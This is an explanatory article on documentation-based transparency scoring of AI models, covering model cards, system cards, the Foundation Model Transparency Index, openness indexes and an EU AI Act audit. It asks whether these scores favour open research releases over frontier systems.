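# Documentation-Based Scoring of AI Models: Does It Favour Open Research Releases over Frontier Systems?

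## What does a documentation-based score measure?

A documentation-based score is a grade that an assessor gives an artificial intelligence (AI) model based on what its developer has disclosed, without testing the model. The assessor gathers what the developer has published, such as technical reports, web pages and legal filings, and checks it against a list of indicators. One indicator might be whether the developer discloses the size of the training data, and another whether it names the uses it forbids. A rubric is the list of indicators together with the rules and weights used to turn the results into a score.

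People who need to compare AI models often have little to go on besides documentation. A hospital can seldom run its own tests on a large model, but reading documents costs almost nothing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to read the documents and scored 50 models for under $3. Critics complain that such scores favour open research releases, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models, over frontier systems, the most capable models of their time. Judging this complaint requires knowing the documents, which their inventors intended for readers, with little thought to scorers.

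### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. They were worried about bias, because commercial face-analysis software had made more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and such faults were found only after the software was in use. A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are the groups or conditions across which performance might vary, such as age, skin type or lighting, and the quantitative analyses give results for each group and for combinations of groups. One of the paper's two example cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program's "smiling"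 labels were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups.

The model card format calls for less detail about training data than about evaluation data. The template says that training data "may not be possible to provide in practice". Mitchell and colleagues accept that the data may be proprietary, in which case they ask for basic details of how different groups are represented in it. They also accept that companies and academic groups may choose different levels of detail, and they do not expect anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. Their second example, a card for a classifier of toxic comments, lists the training data as proprietary. A developer can therefore fill in a model card as intended and still fail an indicator on what data the model was trained on.

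A datasheet covers the data in far more depth. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet on its operating characteristics and test results. Its questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues ask, for example, who collected the data, how much crowdworkers earned, and whether the people in the dataset knew about the collection and consented to it. They tried the questions on product teams at two large technology companies, then reworded them to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they say the questions are not a checklist. A rubric, by contrast, reduces a paragraph of explanation to a yes or a no.

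"System card" has had two meanings. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, a proposal from Meta by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, uses the term for documentation of a whole product, such as a ranked news feed, that combines several models with human reviewers and ordinary software. A card for any one of the models would not show how the parts interact, so the system card has a diagram of the whole system, links to the components' model cards, and a walk-through of one example input.

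Frontier developers now use the name for a long report on a new system's hazards, tests and safeguards. An early example is the card appended to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes the model's safety problems and then what the company did about them before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. About 30 of them cover evaluations of catastrophic risk, and nearly 50 cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Training data and process take up less than a page, which describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic promises to use only crowd-work platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but it doesn't give a pay figure, which a datasheet would include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra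 System Card* (2026) describes the training data in a single sentence, as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, in part to reduce personal information.

Document titles don't reliably tell a scorer which format a document follows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many people still call these long reports "model cards". *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published system cards, Google published model cards for its Gemini models, and Microsoft published "transparency notes" that served much the same purpose as a system card.

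The most important difference between documentation formats for scoring is which part of a model's life they cover. Upstream disclosure covers the data, labour, computing power and code that went into a model. Downstream disclosure covers how people obtain and use the model after release, and how the developer monitors and restricts it. A datasheet is nearly all upstream disclosure. A frontier developer's system card mostly contains test results for the finished model and downstream disclosure, mainly about safeguards.

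### Kinds of release

A closed model, such as Claude Fable 5.1, is available to outsiders only through the developer's products or programming interface. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) emphasizes in its definition that input text becomes output text through a procedure hidden from the user, which may involve several models and filters.

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* uses a somewhat stricter definition, which also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can process), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model. Neither definition requires the developer to release the training data. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss has a permissive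 Apache 2.0 licence, but *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the information behind its training is not open. Most open models are of this kind, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods. For the Olmo 3 family, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the text on which they trained the base models, the larger pool of 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) from which they drew the main training set, intermediate versions of the models, the code for training and evaluation, and the training logs. A researcher can trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to documents in the training set. It isn't always clear which models qualify as fully open, though. *Instella* (2025)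 counts a model as completely transparent if it comes with data recipes, preprocessing scripts and training code, although a recipe for a dataset discloses less than the dataset itself. An indicator for whether a developer discloses the training data needs a rule for such cases.

"Open-weight" describes what people can download, while "research model" describes who built a model and for what purpose. gpt-oss is open-weight, but it comes from a company that sells frontier systems. A university laboratory could train a model for a study and keep the weights private. Olmo 3 and BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, are both open-weight research models. When "open models" top a ranking, it matters which ones, because the developers of gpt-oss and Olmo 3 both release the weights but differ widely in what they disclose about training.

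The finding that open models are well documented also risks being circular. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a release is, lists a model card and a data card (a summary of a dataset) among the components of an open release. Under that definition, documentation is part of what makes a model open.

### From documents to a number

In the simplest rubric, each indicator i has a weight wᵢ and a value xᵢ, which is 1 if the developer discloses the item and 0 if not. The score is

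S = (Σ wᵢxᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

The score S is the total weight of the disclosed items divided by the total weight of all items, so it runs from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed). For example, suppose two invented models are scored on four indicators: data, computing power, usage policy and hazard tests. Model A is a research release whose makers describe its data and computing power and list prohibited uses, but have published no hazard tests. Model B is a commercial system whose makers publish their hazard tests and a usage policy, but don't disclose how they built it.

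| Indicator | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the training data | 1 | 0 |
| Computing power used in training | 1 | 0 |
| Results of hazard tests | 0 | 1 |
| Prohibited uses | 1 | 1 |

If every weight is 1, Model A scores 3/4 = 0.75 and Model B scores 2/4 = 0.50. If the scorer instead gives hazard tests a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1, the total weight is 6, so Model A scores 3/6 = 0.50 and Model B scores (3 + 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The ranking reverses even though neither developer has changed its documentation.

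Rubrics in actual use are longer. Mamirov and colleagues divide 100 points among eight sections. Safety evaluation gets 25 points, for items such as hallucinations, deception and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). Critical risks, including chemical, biological and cyber risks, get 20. The training dataset gets 7 points and energy use gets 1. Their scorers also choose among three labels for each item instead of two: "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The rubric's designer therefore has to pick a value of xᵢ between 0 and 1 for the middle label.

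A program searches the public web for evidence on each item and collects passages from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then label the item independently, and the majority label is used. Mamirov and colleagues chose public sources because they wanted to score what a regulator or a customer could find. By their description, Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index relies instead on information that developers supply.

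### Practice, disclosure, score and harm

It is easy to read far too much into a score like 0.75. Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could help someone build a weapon. Running the test is practice, and publishing the result is disclosure. A scorer then enters a 1 if they find the publication and a 0 if they don't. How much the model could really help someone build a weapon is a separate matter, which testing, publishing and scoring do not change.

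Disclosure can differ from practice, since a developer may test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish an account that makes its work look better than it is. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and they doubt that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards, whether deliberate or not. They recommend outside audits as a complement. Gebru and colleagues say much the same of datasheets, which they do not present as proof of what a dataset contains. A safety-practice scorecard, which rates how a developer manages hazards, is meant to measure practice more directly than a general disclosure rubric.

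A documentation-based score also depends on what the scorer's search finds. For Mamirov and colleagues, "absent" means that the search found no relevant information, not necessarily that none exists. Chae and colleagues observe that developers on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, frequently bury safety information in a general README, the introductory text file of a software project. If a scorer overlooks that information, the developer gets a zero for something it did disclose.

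A documentation-based score is least informative about harm. On an indicator for whether a developer publishes its hazard tests, publication scores 1 whatever the tests showed. Anthropic gets the point for disclosing its judgement that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it would get the same point for reporting a clean result for a harmless model. The same system card covers two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks certain high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. Grading the card gives both the same score, although they differ in what a user can get out of them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which covers an earlier pair of models, assesses the transparency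 and verifiability of the reporting and does not set out to evaluate the models.

### Three claims in one complaint

The complaint that documentation-based scores favour open research releases over frontier systems contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that open releases rank higher by score. Published scores can settle this if the comparison separates fully open models from merely open-weight ones.

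Another claim is that the scoring method causes the difference. A high score for Olmo 3 does not establish this, since its developers disclose more about data and code than Anthropic or OpenAI do, and the score may simply reflect that. To show that the method is responsible, a critic has to show that the ranking changes when the indicators, weights or search rules change and the documents stay the same, as happened with Models A and B.

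The last claim is that the scores are misleading about risk. Testing it requires a measure of risk that does not come from the documentation. The claim has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, scores are unrelated to risk, so a buyer who reads the score as a safety rating learns nothing about safety. In the stronger version, models with higher scores pose more risk, so a buyer who trusts the score ends up with the more dangerous model. Either version could be true even if open and closed models scored the same on average.

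## Do open models score higher on transparency and openness indexes?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the longest run of evidence on whether open releases score higher. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities published it in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. They score companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run) out of 100 for their flagship models. Developers of open models had a higher average score than developers of closed models in all three editions, but in 2025 the best-known open-weight developers scored below Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

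### How the Transparency Index works

The rubric has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In 2023 and 2024, it had 32 indicators on upstream disclosure, 33 on the model itself (its properties, capabilities, risks and so on) and 35 on downstream disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rewrote most of the rubric in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and the split is now 34, 30 and 36. They kept 9 indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and created the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones.

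A company whose score fell between 2024 and 2025 did not necessarily disclose less, because some indicators changed. Several became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could once earn the point for describing its model's capabilities with a phrase as vague as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically aimed for in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable product. Other points became easier to earn, such as the one for energy use. A company that trained its model on rented hardware and doesn't know how much energy the training used can earn that point by saying so and naming the supplier.

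Only one of the 100 indicators concerns whether the weights are public, so a developer directly loses only one point for keeping them closed. The indicator on releasing code for training and running the model also hardly separates open from closed developers, since only IBM satisfied it in 2025.

The team gathered its information differently in each edition. In 2023 it searched for information that ten companies had published, scored it, and let the companies contest the scores. In 2024 it asked 19 companies to write their own reports, indicator by indicator, and 14 did. Companies could use these reports to publish information for the first time. In 2025 only 7 of 23 companies agreed to write one. The team picked six more companies for their importance to the field, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and compiled reports on them from public sources.

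For those six companies, the team also had an AI agent built on Claude 4 look for the same information. On average, the agent found material that the human searchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found for 8. The team added the agent's finds before scoring, and overlooked material doesn't always lower a score, but the comparison suggests that the 2023 search, which relied on humans alone, missed a good deal of what companies had published.

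Two team members then scored each report independently. Wan and colleagues report that the scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions in 2025, up from 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The average score at that stage was about 31 out of 100, and two people who each awarded 31 points at random would agree 57% of the time. The scorers' agreement rate was about three quarters of the way from that level to 100%. They disagreed on 10 or 11 indicators per company and settled these by discussion, so a difference of two or three points between companies means little.

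Companies saw their draft scores and could reply. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by almost 10 points, from about 31 to 40.69. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points, the most of any company. The scores therefore partly reflect how much work each company puts into the Index.

### The 2023 and 2024 editions

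Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) presented the first edition's results as poor for all ten companies, which scored 37 on average. The three open developers averaged 51.3 and the seven closed ones 30.9. Among the open developers, Meta scored 54 for Llama 2, Hugging Face 53 for BLOOMZ (a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions) and Stability AI 47 for an image generator. OpenAI, with 48 for GPT-4, was the only closed developer in the top four.

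BLOOMZ scored only five points higher than GPT-4. It also scored one point lower than Llama 2, although its makers had published far more about their training data than Meta had. Upstream disclosure accounted for only about a third of the available points, so a research release couldn't gain a large lead just by publishing its data and code.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators. The average score rose to 58, and all eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by an average of 19 points. StarCoder, a code-writing model from the BigCode research collaboration, scored highest, with 85.

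Most of the jump came from the switch to self-written reports, in which companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 with a closed model, and about half of its points came from information it had not published before. It scored well above Meta (60) and Mistral (55), which had both released their weights. Open developers still had the higher average, but Wan and colleagues note that the gap was smaller than in 2023. A closed developer could evidently score highly by answering the team's questions, without releasing its model.

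### The 2025 scores

The 2025 edition covers 13 companies. In the customer column below, "both" means that a company offers a consumer app and a programming interface for other businesses.

| Developer | Model | Weights | Customers | Report compiled by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Businesses | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Businesses | Company | 72 |
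| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Businesses | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Both | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Both | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Businesses | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Both | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Both | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Consumers | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Both | Index team | 26 |
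| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | Both | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Consumers | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Both | Index team | 14 |

One passage of the 2025 paper gives some companies different scores from those in the table, including 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta. The table's scores are almost certainly the final ones, because they add up to 529, which matches the paper's published average of 40.69 across 13 companies. They also match the scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from CRFM, the Stanford research centre that hosts the Index. CRFM's site still presents the December 2025 edition as the latest, so none of these scores covers newer systems such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

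The five open developers averaged 50.0 and the eight closed developers 34.9. Much of the 15-point gap comes from IBM, whose 95 is the highest score in the Index's history. Without IBM, the open average drops to 38.8. If Writer, the top closed developer, is also removed for a fair comparison, the closed average drops to 29.6 and the open group leads by about 9 points. The median, however, is higher for closed developers (37) than for open ones (32, DeepSeek's score).

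A gap of 15 points among only 13 companies is weak evidence of a general difference between open and closed developers. If the companies were a random sample, the standard error of the gap (roughly, how much it would vary from one sample to another) would also be about 15 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap this large. The two groups' scores also overlap. Of the 40 possible pairs of one open and one closed developer, the open developer scores higher in 24, compared with about 20 expected if openness made no difference.

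In the 2025 results, closed frontier developers scored higher than the leading open ones, which goes against the complaint that these scores disadvantage frontier systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 40.7, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models Wan and colleagues call arguably the most prominent open ones, averaged 29.7. The size of the lead depends on who counts as a frontier developer. The team included xAI for its place at the technical frontier, and adding its score of 14 lowers the closed average to 34.0 and the lead from 11 points to about 4.

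Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the closed companies, averaged 41.3 in 2023 and almost the same in 2025, although the rubric changed in between. Meta's score rose from 54 to 60, then fell to 31. It had published a technical report on Llama 2 with details such as the categories of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent, but it released none for Llama 4. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which joined the Index in 2025, lowered the open average further.

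Three companies changed their type of release between 2024 and 2025, which gives a rough before-and-after test. AI21 Labs and IBM both moved from a closed flagship to an open-weight one, and both wrote their own reports each time. AI21 Labs fell from 75 to 66, while IBM rose from 64 to 95, so the two cases give no clear sign that opening the weights raises a score. IBM gained 12 points upstream, 6 on the model itself and 13 downstream, and the weights themselves account for at most one of those 31 points. Mistral moved from the open-weight Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3 and fell from 55 to 18, with 15 of the 37 lost points in upstream disclosure. This fits the idea that closed releases score lower, but Mistral had also stopped writing its own report, and the team had made the rubric stricter.

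### Business customers and self-written reports

Besides having open weights, IBM and AI21 Labs, the two open developers with high scores, both sell mainly to businesses and wrote their own reports. Either of these facts could explain their scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the data came from or how the developer tested the model. Consumers rarely ask these questions. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68.0, compared with 30.3 for the seven that serve both markets and 22.5 for the two that serve mainly consumers.

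Self-written reports make a similar difference. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54.1, and the six whose reports the team compiled averaged 25.0. A company can report facts that outsiders couldn't find, such as how it organizes its staff. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points. These companies also seem to be more open in general. They averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the rest, on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use or a log of changes to the model. Writing a report is unlikely to have produced that difference.

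Comparing open and closed developers within each of these groups gives some idea of what openness adds.

| Companies compared | Open average | Closed average |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 50.0 (5 companies) | 34.9 (8) |
| Sell mainly to businesses | 80.5 (2) | 55.5 (2) |
| Serve both markets | 29.0 (2) | 30.8 (5) |
| Serve mainly consumers | 31.0 (1) | 14.0 (1) |
| Wrote their own report | 64.0 (3) | 46.8 (4) |
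| Team compiled the report | 29.0 (2) | 23.0 (4) |

Open developers lead in four of the five subgroups, so differences in customers or reports don't fully explain the overall gap. But they have no advantage among companies that serve both markets, the group that contains most of the frontier developers. Some of these averages are based on only one or two companies, and could have changed a great deal if the team had made a single different choice, such as scoring Microsoft or Nvidia, which both declined to take part.

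Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety. All five are large, well-funded American companies under similar public pressure. Meta was the only one with an open flagship model, and it had the lowest score of the five.

### Similar scores for different disclosures

OpenAI's 35 and DeepSeek's 32 look like nearly the same result. The companies earned their points in very different ways, and the published data allow a calculation of how different. Wan and colleagues report the share of indicators on which each pair of companies received the same mark. For OpenAI and DeepSeek it is 53%, so they differ on 47 of the 100 indicators. If both companies satisfied n indicators, then OpenAI alone satisfied 35 − n and DeepSeek alone satisfied 32 − n, and these must add up to 47:

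(35 − n) + (32 − n) = 47, so n = 10

OpenAI and DeepSeek had only 10 disclosures in common. OpenAI made 25 that DeepSeek did not, and DeepSeek made 22 that OpenAI did not. Anthropic and OpenAI had 33 in common, and OpenAI made only two that Anthropic did not.

Across the Index, the open developers' lead comes more from upstream disclosure than from any other part of the rubric. Because open and closed developers earn their points on different topics, the comparison depends heavily on how many indicators the designers give each topic. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends much less on that choice, because Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did and more.

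### Missing research releases

The 2025 edition includes no research releases such as Olmo or BLOOM, so it cannot show whether they outscore frontier systems. The team excludes non-profit and academic developers, including the makers of both models, on the grounds that their practices naturally differ from those of companies.

The Index's evidence on research releases consists mainly of BLOOMZ in 2023 and StarCoder in 2024. Both scored higher than OpenAI's flagship of the same year, by 5 points in 2023 and by 36 in 2024, when OpenAI scored 49. Two models are a small sample, and StarCoder's makers also benefited from writing their own report. Nobody has published a score for Olmo 3 on the 2025 rubric, where many of the points concern topics such as usage statistics, enforcement of usage policies and large customers. A research laboratory may have little to report on these, although it could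 gain points by explaining why the information is missing.

### Indexes that score openness itself

Olmo's reputation for topping rankings comes from a different kind of index, in which assessors grade how open a release is. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) designed the European Open Source AI Index to deal with developers who advertise their models as "open source" with little justification. Their standard example is Llama, which Meta markets as open source while opening very little except the weights. They had started in July 2023 with a smaller list called Opening Up ChatGPT. They argue that openness comes in degrees and has several parts, like press freedom, which indexes measure by combining political, legal and cultural conditions.

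The definitions published by the European Open Source AI Index cover 14 features of a release:

- the training data of the base model and of the model that people finally use
- the weights of both
- the training code
- documentation of the code and of the hardware
- a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet
- a packaged release, an unrestricted programming interface, and open-source licences for the whole project

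*Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) explains that developers often publish the data they used for fine-tuning, the later training that gives a model a role such as assistant, but withhold the much larger base data. The index treats the two sets separately because a single indicator for "training data" would have to label such a release either open or closed, and both labels would be misleading.

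The 27 August 2026 version of the list has 123 entries. YuLan-Mini, from a school at a Chinese university, ranks first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, then BLOOMZ and Olmo 3. OpenAI's gpt-oss is 61st, IBM's Granite 71st, Llama 4 86th and Alibaba's Qwen 118th. Some neighbouring entries may be tied, so only large differences in rank are meaningful.

The list ranks only models that could arguably be called open. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini are not on it, so it cannot show whether open models score higher than closed frontier systems.

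Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and compares AI models, launched its Openness Index in December 2025. The index includes closed models. Assessors read what the developer has published and award up to 18 points, which they convert to a scale of 0 to 100. Six points are for availability, which covers whether people can get the model and on what terms. The other twelve are for what Artificial Analysis calls transparency, which covers training data, methods and code. The assessors score the data for pre-training (the main training run) and post-training separately, then average the two scores.

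Readers can use the published rules to reconstruct how individual models reach their scores. The table below includes Nemotron Nano 9B v2, a small open-weight model from the chip maker Nvidia.

| Component | Maximum | Maximum for a closed model | Olmo 3 | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Licence for the weights | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
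| Access to training data | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Licence for the data | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Description of methods | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Training code | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 18 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| Score out of 100 | 100 | 78 | 89 | 67 | 6 |

Olmo 3 loses two points because people who use its training data have to credit the source. OpenAI's o3 gets its only point for access through an API that hides its raw reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received two points for access because its API showed everything the model generated. On Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard, o3 shares last place with GPT-5 nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

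### Why closed models score low by construction

Olmo 3 scores 83 points higher than o3 on the openness index's 100-point scale, a gap of 15 out of 18 points before conversion. A closed model cannot earn 4 of those 15 points because they require public weights. Closed models whose interfaces show all their output earn another point that o3 does not. The remaining 10 points are for data, methods and code, and the rules would allow OpenAI to earn them without releasing the model. The public weights requirement therefore accounts for 22 of the 83 points, and what OpenAI chose to publish accounts for the rest.

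In practice a closed developer is unlikely to reach 78. It would have to publish all its training data and its complete training code under permissive licences, and a competitor with enough computing power could then rebuild the model. The developer would then have little reason to keep the weights secret. The index also gives no points for hazard tests, safeguards or monitoring, so a 200-page system card on these subjects would not raise a closed model's score.

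The European index would penalise closed models at least as much if it included them. Seven of its 14 features require the data, weights, code, package or licences themselves. A closed developer could earn credit for documentation such as its papers and model card, but the criteria for these require comprehensive accounts of how it built the system.

The Model Openness Framework assigns each model a class, while the other indexes assign a number. The lowest class, Open Model, requires public weights and documentation. The middle class, Open Tooling, also requires the code for training and testing, and the highest, Open Science, requires the training data too. A closed model doesn't qualify for any class, however well its developer documents it.

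o3's low position on an openness index mostly confirms that it is closed, which was already known. It is poor evidence that documentation-based scoring in general works against frontier systems. Artificial Analysis does not treat a low score as a fault. It acknowledges that competition, safety and regulation can all be reasons to withhold information, and says it does not presume an "optimal" score. Reading the index as a ranking of responsible developers adds a judgement that Artificial Analysis did not make.

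### Fully open models and popular open-weight models

The openness indexes are more informative about the differences among open models, which are very large. The models that share the top score of 89 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard all come from three research organizations: the Allen Institute for AI, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Institute of Foundation Models, which makes the K2 models. The highest commercial entry is Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with 83. Nvidia's earlier Nemotron Nano scored 67, so a large company can come close to the research groups if it publishes enough of its data and training code.

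The more widely known open-weight models do much worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets all six points for availability, because anyone can download it and use it with hardly any restrictions, but it gets none for training data. Under the scoring rules, its total must therefore be between 33 and 67, depending on what the assessors award for methods and code. Artificial Analysis describes OpenAI's disclosure beyond the weights and licence as minimal, which suggests a score near the bottom of that range. Llama 3.3, by contrast, gets only one point out of three for its licence but partial credit for training data, because Meta disclosed some details.

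The result of comparing "open" with "closed" models therefore depends on which open models the assessor picks. The open average on this index would be 89 if the group were Olmo, Apertus and K2, but far lower if it were gpt-oss, Llama and similar models. The 2025 Transparency Index left out non-profit and academic developers, so its open group was much like the second one. Within that group, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 80.5, while the other three developers averaged 29.7.

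But IBM's score of 95 does not mean that Granite is as open as Olmo. Four of the models in the 2025 Transparency Index were also among the 99 entries in the European Open Source AI Index's July 2025 list.

| Model | Transparency Index 2025 (out of 100) | European index, July 2025 (rank out of 99) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 46 |
| Qwen 3 | 26 | 54 |
| Granite 3.3 | 95 | 56 |
| Llama 4 | 31 | 63 |

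Granite scores more than 60 points higher than the other three models on the Transparency Index but ranks in the middle of them on the European list. This is most likely because IBM answered nearly all the Transparency Index team's questions, many of which were about policies, customers and monitoring, whereas the European assessors want the data, code and scientific papers themselves. A developer can also satisfy the Transparency Index's data access indicator by giving an outside party the data without releasing it to everyone. A model can therefore be open-weight and extremely well documented without being fully open.

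A model's position also depends on whether its developer built it on another developer's model. In the August 2026 European list, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 is 4th, but its Tülu, which it built on Meta's Llama 3.1, is 33rd. The institute can publish all of its own work on Tülu, but it can't publish Meta's training data. Artificial Analysis has a similar rule, and its *Openness Index Methodology* notes that limited disclosure about a base model may hold down the score of any model that another developer builds on it.

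Large companies also release some models that rank far above their best-known ones. In the same European list, Meta's speech-recognition system Omnilingual ASR is 16th and its small language model MobileLLM 17th, while Llama 4 is 86th. OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper is 20th, about 40 places above gpt-oss. A company's staff and general policies are much the same for all its models, so these differences probably depend more on the purpose and commercial value of each release than on whether the company is willing to publish at all.

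## How do audits against legal requirements rank open and closed models?

In an audit against legal requirements, the assessor takes the indicators from a law. Researchers have scored models this way against a 2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act and, since early 2026, against the final Act's requirement to publish a summary of training content. Open models from outside the large companies came first both times. Open-weight models from large companies did not consistently rank above closed ones. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA scored lower than GPT-4, and in December 2026 DeepSeek-V4 had a lower transparency grade than GPT-6 Astra.

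### The 2023 audit of the draft AI Act

*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored the flagship models of ten developers. It was published in June 2023, a day after the European Parliament adopted its version of the Act. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues identified 22 requirements in the draft for developers of foundation models and scored the 12 that they could check from public information. Three of these concerned data, two computing power, four the model itself (such as its results on standard benchmarks) and three deployment (such as where the developer offers the model).

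The draft described these requirements only in general terms, so the auditors had to decide what would earn each mark. They wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, for a maximum total of 48. Two of them scored every developer independently, and the whole team then settled the final marks in discussion.

The two scorers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

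κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of marks on which the scorers agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0.74 means their agreement was about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect, close to the estimate for the Transparency Index's scorers in 2025.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and BigScience | Open | 36 |
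| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Open | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | Closed | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed | 25 |
| LLaMA | Meta | Open | 21 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 7 |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | Closed | 5 |

Among these seven models, the open ones averaged 28.7 and the closed ones 16.0. Much of that gap comes from Claude and Luminous, whose developers had published very little. The two research releases, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, scored higher than every closed model in the table, while LLaMA, the open model from a large company, scored lower than PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

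Open and closed developers also earned their points on different requirements. GPT-NeoX, from the research group EleutherAI, got 19 of the 20 points for data and computing power, but only 10 of the remaining 28. PaLM 2 got 11 of the 12 points for deployment and 16 of the remaining 36. Bommasani and colleagues think this reflects the developers' different aims. Groups that release models openly often value transparency, so they describe what went into the model, but they can't easily monitor or control a model that anyone can download. A company that sells access can do both, but it may withhold details of its training data for competitive or legal reasons.

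BLOOM and GPT-4 did well on partly different requirements. A hypothetical developer that received the better of their two marks on each requirement would have scored 42 in the audit, compared with 36 for BLOOM and 25 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore ahead by a combined 6 points on some requirements, and BLOOM was ahead by a combined 17 on others. The auditors used the figure of 42 to argue that developers could meet most of the draft's demands with practices already in use.

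Developers of both open and closed models did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing, where many received 0 or 1. The draft also required developers to describe the risks they had not reduced and explain why they couldn't, but none of the ten did so.

### The ten requirements left out

The auditors chose only requirements that they could check from public information, which left out ten of the 22. They acknowledge that the omitted requirements include a few of the most substantive ones, and that their scores therefore make full compliance look easier than it is.

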